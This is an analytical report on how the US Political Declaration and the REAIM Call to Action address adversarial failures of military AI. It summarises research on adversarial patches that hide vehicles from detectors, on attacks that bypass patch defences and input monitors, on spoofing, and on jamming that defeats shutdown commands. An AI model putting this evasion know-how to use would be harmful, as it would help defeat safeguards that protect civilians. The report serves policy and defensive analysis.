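# Robustness commitments in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and the REAIM summits

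## What the documents are and what they are being tested for

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration) is a set of non-binding guidelines that the United States launched in 2023 for armed forces that develop or use AI. A separate series of international summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has produced three more texts: the Call to Action (2023), the Blueprint for Action (2024) and the Pathways to Action (2026). Dozens of governments have endorsed at least one of the four. Each text addresses preventing failures in military AI or limiting the damage, often in only a line or two on testing, safeguards or oversight. Unlike most other users of AI, armed forces use it against people who want it to fail, and it is not obvious that the drafters had such people in mind.

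### Four texts in three years

The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence ran the first REAIM summit, a two-day meeting in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, think tanks, universities and campaign groups. The summit closed with a Call to Action addressed to all of these groups (REAIM, 2023). Its last line invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, and a company could support it on the same footing as a government.

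On 16 February 2023, at the same summit, the US State Department issued the first version of the Declaration, "the February text". *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, presented it as a statement of American positions on how the world's militaries should use AI. Other states endorsed a later version, "the November text", and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states on 1 November 2023. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), prints the November text in full. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, worked on the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. The Declaration is addressed only to governments, and every measure in it begins with "States should". Although it was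 first issued at a REAIM summit, it is not a REAIM document, and *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, in Just Security, describes it as a complementary American initiative.

The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised it, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Its outcome document was the Blueprint for Action, which South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called a "declarative document" in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). REAIM (2024) invited states to "join" the Blueprint, and welcomed companies, universities and other organisations to "support and associate with" it.

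The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Spain hosted it in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February. REAIM (2026) again addressed the outcome document, the Pathways to Action, to everyone from states to civil society, but the list of endorsers that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) contains only states.

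### What an endorsing state takes on

These texts are political commitments, not treaties. They are public undertakings between states that create no obligation under international law. Human Rights Watch (2019), in a submission about a different declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities, defined this kind of document as one in which states commit to political goals through individual and coordinated action. A government endorses such a document by publicly associating itself with the text, without signing or ratifying anything.

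The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, has given the most recent authoritative account of how non-binding agreements differ from treaties. In June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional definition in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). It covers a written agreement between states, or involving international organisations, that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended, not on its title. Fife points to a dispute between Somalia and Kenya in which the International Court of Justice did not treat the title "memorandum of understanding" as decisive. A sentence disclaiming legal force will normally be enough to show that the participants did not intend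 to be bound, unless the rest of the document contradicts it.

The three REAIM documents contain no such sentence, so their legal character has to be inferred from their other features, all of which suggest that they are not treaties. None of them uses the word "shall", and a text that a university or an arms manufacturer can join does not look like a treaty. Such a text may not even be an "agreement" in the Commission's sense, since the Commission's project excludes private bodies. The Declaration's status is even clearer. Its American sponsors described it as a set of non-legally binding guidelines, and Steene and Jenks write that it neither adds to nor alters the obligations of endorsing states.

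Two qualifications follow from the words "as such". A non-binding text can still have indirect legal relevance, for instance when a court uses it as evidence of how states understand a binding treaty. The rest of international law also still applies, so an unlawful attack on civilians remains unlawful whether or not the attacker endorsed a text on AI.

Governments like non-binding instruments because they are easy to use. In a 2025 submission to the Commission, the United States praised their flexibility and noted that the president can enter into one without the approval of Congress. The Congressional Research Service explains in *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) that the State Department must then send Congress the text of any such instrument likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, along with the legal authority for it, and must in most cases publish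 both. The Department has reported a multilateral "Political Understanding" on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which is usually called the Political Declaration. The Research Service describes no duty to report whether the armed forces later did what the text called for.

Endorsement does create an expectation. The U.S. government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, older instructions for American negotiators, says that such texts may carry "significant moral or political weight". Human Rights Watch went further, writing that they shape how states behave. It was campaigning for a declaration at the time, and the claim needs testing case by case, because a government faces consequences for ignoring a political commitment only if somebody notices, cares and is in a position to object.

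### The systems and the vocabulary

The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", and Steene and Jenks warn against reading the phrase as a euphemism for autonomous weapons. It covers weapons, decision-support systems that help commanders and officials choose a course of action, and software that collects and combines intelligence. It also covers systems for finance, payroll and accounting, and programs that help decide whom to recruit, retain or promote. Steene and Jenks understand AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and autonomy as a spectrum on which a system operates without further human intervention once activated.

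The REAIM texts are about as broad. The Blueprint's opening paragraph covers uses from command and control to training and logistical support. A group of governmental experts that meets in Geneva negotiates separately on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and the texts considered here deliberately cover much more than that group does. A single sentence about safeguards therefore has to apply to both a payroll program and a missile, so drafters use the word "appropriate". Steene and Jenks explain that a safeguard should be stricter when the failure it guards against is more serious, which is sensible but also leaves each state to decide how much is enough.

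In this setting, a safeguard is any technical or procedural measure meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm, such as a piece of software or a standing order that forbids using a system in untested conditions. Steene and Jenks give the non-military example of AI-enabled systems on space rockets that monitor the launch and can trigger the rocket's self-destruction. The monitoring is failure detection, the ability of a system or its operators to notice, in time to act, that the system is not behaving as intended. The self-destruction is an extreme case of deactivation, which usually means only disengaging a deployed system or switching it off, by human command or automatically. Detecting a failure in time to act is demanding, and Steene and Jenks prefer the automatic version on rockets because it reacts much faster than a person watching a screen.

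Assurance is the testing, evidence and argument a military uses to satisfy itself that a system is safe, secure and effective. For the rocket, it would be the record of simulations and trials showing that the destruct system fires when it should and only then. Robustness, one of the properties testers look for, is how far a system keeps working as intended when its inputs or surroundings change, including when an opponent changes them.

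That last clause distinguishes two kinds of failure that people ordinarily describe in the same way. Suppose an army uses an image-recognition program to find tanks in drone footage. The engineers trained it on pictures taken in summer, and it begins to miss tanks after the first snowfall, which is an accidental fault. Now suppose the program works well in snow, but the opposing army has captured one of the drones. By trial and error, its technicians find a patterned netting that makes the program classify a tank as a lorry, and they hang it over every tank on the night before an attack.

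The program makes the same mistake in both stories, but snow falls without regard to the battle, and adding winter pictures to the training data largely fixes the problem. The opponent chooses the moment when a missed tank would do the most harm, and starts looking for a new pattern as soon as the old one stops working. Good performance in past winters is therefore decent evidence of how the program will perform next winter, but rather poor evidence of how it will perform against the next enemy.

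Conditions are adversarial when an opponent is trying to make a system fail. The opponent may use deception of the kind just described, corrupt the data the system learns from (data poisoning), jam its signals, or break into the computers it runs on.

### Scope, strength and observability

How much any of the four texts is worth under those conditions depends on three separate questions.

Scope concerns whether a document's wording covers failures caused by an enemy. General terms can be read either way. The phrase "unintended behaviour" might cover the netting as well as the snow, since the army in the example did not intend its program to mistake tanks for lorries. But a reader who thinks of safety as preventing accidents will take the same phrase to mean design errors and bad luck. It therefore matters whether a text names what opponents do, such as manipulating data, because officials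 who want to spend little on the problem can always read general terms narrowly.

The strength of a commitment depends mostly on its verb. A state that writes "we will" describes its own future conduct, while "should" sets a standard without promising to meet it. "Recognise" records an opinion, and a state can recognise a danger without acting on it. "Invite" leaves the task to others, who are free to decline. The grammatical subject also matters, as do qualifiers such as "as applicable", which let the state decide when the commitment applies to it.

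This ranking measures political firmness, not legal force, and American practice shows how ambiguous the vocabulary can be. The United States reserves "shall" and "agree" for binding texts. Its submission to the Commission quotes a standard treaty handbook in which "will" is the milder word that states choose when they do not mean to bind themselves. But the older guidance for American negotiators recommends avoiding "will" in non-binding documents, because it may confuse people about what the participants intended, and prefers "should" or "intend to". The Declaration uses "will" to introduce the list of commitments at its end.

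Observability depends on what evidence would show a breach and who holds it. Some commitments are easy to check. If a state says it will publish a strategy for military AI, anyone can look online to see whether it has. If it says it will test its image-recognition program against deception, the evidence is in test reports that the defence ministry and its contractors hold. They have good reason to keep these secret, since a published list of the patterns that fool the program would help an opponent. Failures in the field are about as hard to see, because the first to learn that a safeguard has failed may well be the opponent who defeated it, and that opponent would want to keep the method secret. A commitment can therefore be broad and firmly worded even though nobody outside the defence ministry can tell whether the state is keeping it.

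The word "verification" is especially confusing here because it means different things in engineering and arms control. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and the validation that usually accompanies it means checking that the system does what its users need. Developers and armed forces do both themselves. In arms control, verification means that others check whether a state has kept its commitments, as international inspectors do at chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. A ministry could therefore complete every engineering test without any verification in the arms control sense. In the sections that follow, "outside verification" means checking by someone outside the state's defence establishment.

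The REAIM texts use "verification" of military AI in the engineering sense. The Blueprint lists it with "validation and accreditation", and the Pathways document lists it with "testing, evaluation, validation". The arms-control sense appears once, in a Blueprint passage about AI as a tool that could help inspectors monitor compliance with other agreements.

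## Detecting a failure and shutting down when an enemy causes it

Trials, failure detection and deactivation work reasonably well against failures caused by snow, worn-out cameras and programming mistakes, but an opponent who knows about these safeguards can often find a way around them.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers can use a run of trials without a failure to put an upper bound on a system's failure rate. If the system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long run without failures unlikely, so testers set the 95% upper bound at the value of p for which the chance of such a run is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n above about 30, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore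 about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000.

The difficulty is that p is not a fixed property of a program, like its size in megabytes. It is an average over the situations in which people use the program:

p = Σ q(x) f(x)

Here q(x) is the share of cases in which situation x occurs, and f(x) is the chance that the program fails in that situation. The trials bound p for the mix of situations on the test range, and that bound holds in the field only if the mix there is similar. An opponent looks for situations where f(x) is large and then causes them.

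The patterned netting from the tank example shows how much the two rates can differ. In an invented case, something resembling the pattern appears by chance in one test picture in 1,000, and the program always misses the tank when it does. The true failure rate on the range is 0.1%, so there is about a 74% chance that 300 trials will produce no failures. The testers correctly report that the failure rate is below 1%. Then the opposing army hangs the netting over every tank, and the program misses all of them. Every drone fails at the same time because they all run the same software, whereas independent faults at a rate of 1% would affect about one drone in a fleet of 100.

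Hiring people to attack the system during trials helps, but 300 failed attacks put a bound only on the success rate of attacks like those 300, and the quality of the attacks depends heavily on what the hired attackers know. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection from overhead cameras, therefore uses two kinds of attack. The first, which is the most practical for an attacker, is made with no knowledge of the defence, while the second uses a pattern tailored to the defence and is the hardest to defend against.

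Captured equipment makes it realistic to assume that an attacker knows how a system works. After a Russian drone struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, Ukrainian experts examined its onboard computer. Officials said that the computer was unencrypted and that its code showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

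Simulated tests can also mislead a ministry about which attack to prepare for. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patterns to hide cars from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector. They measured its "objectness" score, an estimate of whether an object is present at a given spot. In simulation, a pattern laid around the car worked best, cutting the score by up to 85.51%. When they printed the patterns and tested them outdoors, one on the roof worked better, reducing the score to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its normal value.

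### Noticing that something is wrong

The simplest alarm uses the program's own confidence. An image classifier gives each answer a score, and engineers can set it to alert a human whenever the score is low. This catches a fair number of accidental faults, since a tank half buried in snow will often get a low score. But people who design deceptive patterns usually adjust them until the answer they want, such as "lorry", gets a high score, so the classifier doesn't alert anyone.

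Hiding an object is even worse for the defender. Woo and Lee adjusted their patterns to lower the highest objectness score in the picture. When that succeeds completely, the detector draws no box, so there is no detection to question. The operator sees an empty road and has little reason to suspect an attack, since most roads that look empty are empty.

A more independent alarm checks the program's inputs instead of its answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes monitors that continuously check whether incoming data are similar enough to the program's training data. Winter footage should set off the monitor of a program trained only on summer pictures. The review also recommends monitoring the flow of data and the program's response time.

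Such a monitor is usually a trained program too, with blind spots of its own. An opponent who knows about it has to find an input that gets past both programs, which is harder than fooling one. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much harder. It tested 11 published defences against adversarial patches, which are patterns placed in a scene to make a detector go wrong. The tests covered 13 methods of attack, 11 detectors and 94,000 images, and the main task was finding pedestrians. The paper scored results by average precision, which is out of 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the people in a picture and falls as it reports people who are not there.

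With no defence, the detectors scored an average of 30.74 against the patches. The best defence, NutNet, raised the average to 76.53, although the score was only 55.79 in its worst pairing of detector and attack. The lowest score for any defence was 6.43. Defences can help a great deal, so an army that uses none is taking an avoidable risk.

The attackers in that comparison knew the detector but not the defence. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks with full knowledge of both, they could substantially bypass several of the defences. A defence called PAD resisted these attacks well, partly because it relies on a large, complex model that is hard to attack. That model also makes PAD slow, taking about 30 seconds per picture. In a physical test with 540 frames shot on a phone, PAD did worse than many simpler defences because it tended to mistake people for patches.

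In one comparison of six defences, patches that look like ordinary images were the hardest to counter. Against two methods that produce such patches, the defences added at most about 13 points to detectors' scores, compared with up to 43 against a cruder type of patch. But the natural-looking patches also did the least damage, leaving undefended detectors with scores above 70.

Retraining a defence on a wider collection of patches helped, though unevenly. Against one type of patch that was missing from the training data, retraining raised the score with a defence called SAC from 4.17 to 71.29, but with another, Adyolo, only from 18.29 to 22.36. Armies already face this problem in the field. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 think-tank study drawing on dozens of interviews, describes Ukrainian engineers frequently retraining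 their target-recognition models because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage.

Engineers can also harden the detector itself by including attacks in its training. *PBCAT* (2025), which proposes one such method, reports that an ordinary detector scored 0.0 and 0.1 against two attacks that imitate physical patterns. An earlier hardening method raised those scores to 30.1 and 17.7, but it lowered the detector's score against a third attack from 53.9 to 29.9. The new method scored 58.0 against the third attack, so the loss was avoidable, but testers who had tried only the first two attacks would have missed it.

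Cross-checking several sensors gives some further protection, because an opponent must then deceive all of them consistently. However, *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey of drone security, warns that adaptive spoofing, in which the attacker adjusts false signals to pass the checks, can get past simple sensor validation and cause controlled crashes or hijacks.

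### Stopping the system in time

Even a perfect alarm is useless if the operator cannot act on it. Suppose a drone is 15 seconds from its target, an armoured vehicle, when its software locks on to a bus parked nearby instead. The operator needs 8 seconds to notice and another 3 to send the command to break off. These figures are invented, but anyone who designs such a system has to make this kind of calculation. If the link to the drone is working, the command arrives after 11 seconds, with 4 seconds to spare.

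Small changes use up those 4 seconds. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds for small drones at the front, which would leave one or two. Deception uses up the same time. If the software labels the bus "armoured vehicle" and the operator takes 12 seconds instead of 8 to see that the label is wrong, the command reaches the drone just as the drone reaches the bus.

CSIS describes portable Russian equipment that jams signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres of a valuable asset. At an invented speed of 20 metres per second, the drone starts 300 metres from the bus. If the jammer covers 200 metres, the drone enters the jammed zone after 5 seconds, before the operator has noticed the mistake, and the operator may lose the picture needed to notice it. After 11 seconds, when the command should have arrived, the drone is 80 metres from the bus and no command can reach it. If the jammer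 covers 300 metres, the drone is jammed from the start and the operator has no time to stop it.

The soldiers who switched on that jammer were probably only trying to protect their vehicle. They disabled the drone's main safeguard as a side effect, and didn't need to know it existed. A drone's own side can do the same by accident. CSIS cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones.

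A shutdown function also gives the opponent something to attack. Anyone who can imitate the stop command can switch the system off. Encrypting and authenticating commands makes that much harder, but doesn't prevent an opponent from triggering an automatic shutdown by creating conditions that set off the monitor. An opponent who cannot find an input that evades the monitor may still benefit from one that reliably triggers it. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces this risk, but then it misses more real deceptions.

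Deactivation is a good general remedy only when being without the system does no harm. A payroll program that shuts down by mistake can wait for an engineer, and the worst result is late pay. But an interceptor battery that switches itself off during an air raid leaves the people below unprotected, which is what the attacker wants.

### When the link is gone

Because jamming is common, designers must decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of attacks on drones, describes preset responses such as returning to base or self-destructing to prevent capture. A strike drone can also continue its mission without contact.

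Aborting the attack best protects the people around the target, although the drone still has to come down somewhere. But if every drone aborts when it loses its link, a portable jammer becomes a nearly complete defence, and the opponent can use one without knowing how to deceive AI.

Returning to base saves the drone if it can find its way. Opponents jam and falsify satellite navigation signals as well as control signals, so a drone that navigates by satellite may get lost or fly to where the enemy can capture it. If it does get home, it may reveal its crew's location to the enemy and may arrive with a live warhead.

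A drone that carries on with its mission when its link is jammed defeats the jammer, but its operator may be unable to recall it. The gain in success rate is large. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. The CSIS study puts the success rate at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. In the system it describes, the operator confirms a target, and the drone locks on from outside the jammed zone and flies the last stretch by itself. These figures come from interviews rather than controlled trials, and some of the people interviewed sell the equipment. But even a much smaller gain would be hard for an army short of soldiers to turn down.

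CSIS also reports that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions and that engagement decisions remain with people. Under jamming, a person has still chosen the target but can no longer change that decision if a bus pulls up beside it or the weapon locks on to something else.

*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) attributes the spread of AI drones in Ukraine to jamming. Pilots still flew these drones by hand until neural networks took over the final approach. In August, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment said in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can complete a mission after jamming has cut the link.

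On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian specialists whose findings Meduza summarises say the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The specialists believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, and that its software then picks the final target, such as a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts think these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

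This account comes from one side in the war. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. If the account is right, nobody could have called the drone off, however quickly they noticed a problem, because its designers had removed the link that an opponent might jam, which was also the only way to send a stop command. Ukraine is also testing AI systems that select targets independently, in Russian-annexed Crimea, so the incentive to design weapons this way is not limited to one army.

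As a compromise between aborting and carrying on without limits, designers can let a drone continue only towards a target that a person has confirmed, and only within a set time and area. This keeps most of the military benefit, but it does not help if the drone locks onto the wrong target in the last few seconds. It also relies on the drone's own estimate of its position, which an opponent may have falsified.

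### What a text would have to mention

The US Department of Defense had put much of this in writing three weeks before the February text. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal directive of 25 January, requires tests that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires weapons that use AI to be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing. If an autonomous weapon needed approval from senior officials, a modified version may need approval again when the countermeasures expected from an enemy have changed substantially. This addresses the weakness in the 3/n rule.

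The directive also requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If an enemy has jammed the link to the operator, the weapon can only end the engagement. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and designers must take account of interference by "unauthorized parties", a phrase that fits an enemy who tries to seize or trigger the controls.

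Elsewhere the same directive repeats the Pentagon's general principles for AI. One of them calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Paragraph J of the November text covers the same abilities. The Pentagon's principle does not mention an enemy. The Pentagon evidently saw a use for more explicit language when it wrote rules for weapons, which is some evidence that the general wording is not enough.

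An international text that covers payroll software as well as missiles cannot reproduce a directive on weapons, but a few sentences would be enough. They could define failures to include those an opponent causes through deceptive inputs, corrupted data, jamming or intrusion. They could also commit states to testing safeguards against people who are trying to defeat them, and to retesting when opponents change their methods. They would have to mention protecting the monitor and the shutdown function from attack, and deciding before deployment what a system will do when its operator can no longer reach it.

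## February 2023: the Call to Action and the first American text

According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the Hague summit grew out of a parliamentary motion of 2021 that urged Dutch ministers to pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons. Courthouse News describes a milder request, for ministries to look into the need for a legal framework. Either way, the government organised a broad discussion of military AI instead of treaty negotiations, and both texts the summit produced were much weaker than what had been sought.

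Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes how the Dutch prepared for the summit. They presented a plan at the UN General Assembly in 2022, then consulted states region by region, talked to companies and held an expert workshop. The summit had about 25 public panels and a closed meeting of 80 states on the second day, 16 February 2023. Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra announced the Call to Action at the end of that day.

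Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, presented the February text on the same day. AP's *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (2023) quotes her as saying that it "can be a focal point for international cooperation". Neither the Call to Action nor the US text mentions the other. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) thanked the United States for having already responded to the Call, but twelve guidelines take longer than an afternoon to write, so Washington must have prepared its text separately.

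### What the Call to Action covers

The Call to Action has a short preamble and 25 numbered paragraphs. The preamble lists worldwide concerns about military AI, including "the potential unreliability of AI systems", unclear liability and unintended escalation. The word "unreliability" fits occasional failures, such as a program missing some tanks in the snow, better than failures an enemy can cause every time, such as by using netting.

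The Call to Action mentions testing once, in paragraph 8. Endorsing states recognise there that adopting AI too slowly "may result in a military disadvantage", while adopting it without enough research, testing and assurance "may result in inadvertent harm". The reference to military disadvantage is the closest the Call comes to mentioning an opponent, but it implies a rival who adopts AI sooner, not someone who attacks the AI a state already has. The paragraph ends by calling for more exchange of lessons learnt about reducing risk, and does not call for more testing.

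In paragraph 12, endorsing states "reiterate the importance of ensuring appropriate safeguards and human oversight", "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The reminder about time is sensible, but it supports opposite conclusions, either that systems need automatic safeguards because people are too slow, or that a state can expect less of its operators when they have little time. Nothing in the paragraph rules out the second conclusion.

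No paragraph of the Call mentions deception, tampering, jamming or intrusion, though a generous reader could infer an opponent from paragraphs 7 and 10. Paragraph 7 recognises a need to assess risks in "the different military contexts in which AI is applied", which would include a battle against an army that jams and deceives. Paragraph 10 calls for data quality controls from the early design phase onwards, including for training data, and a ministry with good controls would be more likely to notice data that an opponent had corrupted. The Call also contains nothing, even in general terms, about detecting that a system has failed or switching it off.

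The verbs commit endorsing states to very little, especially where the subject is safety.

| Wording | Paragraphs | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "recognise" | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 13, 15 | AI's potential, the limits of what anyone can foresee, the need to assess risks, the danger of adoption without enough testing |
| "reiterate the importance" | 12 | Safeguards and human oversight |
| "should" | 10, 13 | Handling and quality of data, what military users understand about their systems |
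| "encourage" | 11, 18, 23, 24 | Cooperation, dialogue and sharing good practice |
| "invite" | 16, 18, 19, 22, 25 | Research and training, national strategies, practical solutions from academics, joining the Call |
| "are committed to" | 17 | Continuing the global dialogue |
| "will work to ensure" | 6 | Humans remaining responsible and accountable for decisions |

Paragraph 6 has the only "we will" in the list, and it is merely a promise to work towards a goal. The paragraph deals with who is accountable for a mistake. This is important after a missed tank or a bombed bus, but it does not make such mistakes less likely.

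Paragraph 19 would be the easiest to check, but it only invites states to develop national strategies and principles. Some press reports made the Call sound firmer than it was. DutchNews.nl wrote that countries had pledged to take "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", but paragraph 12 only reiterates that these are important.

### Who endorsed it

Published counts of the endorsing states range from 57 to "more than 60". Hoekstra gave the higher figure in his closing speech, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* also reports it. Courthouse News reported on the day that 60 states had joined and another 20 had attended without joining, which is consistent with the 80 at the closed meeting.

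The lower figure, 57, appears in Just Security and in *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. The article cites a Dutch government list dated 21 February, five days after the summit. Fifty-seven is the better number because it comes from a list of names, and Hoekstra was probably using a provisional count. The list's title refers to "Countries and Territories", so some of the names may not be states.

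The endorsers included the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The organisers did not invite the fifth, Russia, after its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine did not attend either, though both countries had highly relevant experience of jamming and drones from the war.

India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel attended but did not endorse the Call, and Austria did not endorse it either. Just Security counts South Africa and Austria among the states that want to ban lethal autonomous weapons completely, so those two may have found the Call too weak.

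China joined the Call, but its representative, Jian Tan, told the summit that countries should work through the United Nations and oppose the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", as iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* reported. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, no later REAIM outcome document has had the support of both China and the United States. Their joint support was the Call's main political achievement, and the loose wording was probably one of the concessions needed to get it.

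### The February text

The American text was more specific from the start. Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023) quotes the State Department's aim of building international consensus on how armed forces can responsibly bring AI and autonomy into their operations. The article in the American Journal of International Law describes the twelve guidelines as an international version of principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted.

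The safeguard clause, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduces with the other eleven, begins by asking states to build two abilities into military AI. One is to notice and avoid "unintended consequences", and the other is to disengage or switch off a deployed system that shows "unintended behavior". The Call to Action leaves out both failure detection and deactivation.

The clause treats both abilities as features that engineers build into every system, without qualifiers such as "appropriate" or "as applicable". An inspector with access to a drone's design could check whether it had a shutdown function. Checking whether the function would work in time, or with the communications link jammed, would be much harder, and the clause sets no standard for either. The November text, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the two abilities only as examples of appropriate safeguards.

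Two further sentences in the February clause call for "other appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of serious failures". States may draw these from safeguards designed for military systems in general or for civilian AI. Military safeguards are a promising source because armies have long experience protecting radios and radars from jamming. Civilian safeguards vary more. A bank's fraud detector has to handle people trying to beat it, but many other civilian safeguards protect only against accidents.

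The word "unintended" can cover enemy deception or only accidents, as in the Pentagon's general AI principles, which the clause closely follows. The preamble, reproduced in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), calls for an approach that will "minimize unintended bias and accidents", without adding attacks to that list. The drafters also left out the explicit language on adaptive adversaries that appears in the Pentagon's recent weapons directive.

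The testing clause comes closer to covering deliberate attacks. It calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI throughout its life. Security normally means protection from people who intend harm, so a state that tested only for accidents would have trouble claiming to have followed the clause in full. But the clause places this testing within a system's "well-defined uses", and an opponent will try to push the system outside them. A state could test a drone thoroughly for its intended missions and learn little about how it behaves when someone feeds it false position data.

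States should also monitor systems that keep learning after deployment, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". This monitoring could reveal that an opponent has corrupted the data such a system learns from, if the damage shows up in the features the state monitors.

Three other clauses bear on whether anyone outside a defence ministry could check what it does:

- States should "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI. Outsiders can easily check only the publishing. The US government told the United Nations in 2024 that it had made its own principles and strategies public.
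- States should develop military AI with "auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures, and documentation". A ministry that did so would have records from which an auditor could reconstruct why a safeguard failed. But the clause does not name an auditor or give anybody a right to see the records, so a ministry could satisfy it by keeping good files and showing them to nobody.
- States should continue discussing responsible practice, including how to apply it to exports of military AI. A buyer may face different opponents from those the maker tested against, and may be unable to retrain the software when they change their methods. The clause asks only for discussion, however, and a state could discuss exports for years without attaching a condition to a single sale.

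Jenkins told the summit that the United States was open to engaging with any country interested in joining. Just Security reported that the text would remain an American document for the time being, while the United States kept seeking comments from others. Months later, the American Journal of International Law noted that no endorsing states had yet been announced.

### "Where is the enforcement mechanism?"

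Jessica Dorsey, an assistant professor of international law at Utrecht University, raised that question in iTnews Asia's report. Dorsey said the Call left states free to develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'". Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, told Gizmodo that the Call offered a "vague and incorrect vision" of military AI.

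Campaigners received the American text just as coldly. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the text's commitments, alongside Russia's, among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN discussions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was less critical. Human Rights Watch challenged Washington to define "appropriate" in a passage about levels of human judgement over weapons. The testing clause uses the same word and is open to the same challenge.

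The most practical criticism came from *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a commentary by an RSIS analyst (Teeratanabodee, 2023). It argued that inviting states to develop strategies was too weak and that the Call should have contained "concrete and trackable" proposals. For instance, each state that supported the Call could have drawn up a roadmap, and the second summit could have reviewed their progress. This would have let outsiders check states' progress without a treaty or an inspectorate.

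Teeratanabodee also objected that the Call treats very different systems alike, and that companies and civil society had no part in drafting it even though it repeatedly stresses their importance. Companies that build and test AI could have told the drafters which plans were feasible.

The organisers argued that governments had to understand military AI before they could write rules for it. Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, admitted that many ministers were "simply insufficiently familiar with the topic". He recalled that in 1995 states had agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone deployed them. He argued that AI was only code, neither good nor evil, and so needed a very different approach from traditional arms control. In his closing speech he described that approach as risk management and called the summit "only the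 starting point of a long process".

The next step was to be a Global Commission. The Dutch government wanted it to clarify definitions and set out the conditions for effective governance. Hoekstra also promised that the Netherlands would keep working for international agreements, so he was presenting the Call as a step towards rules.

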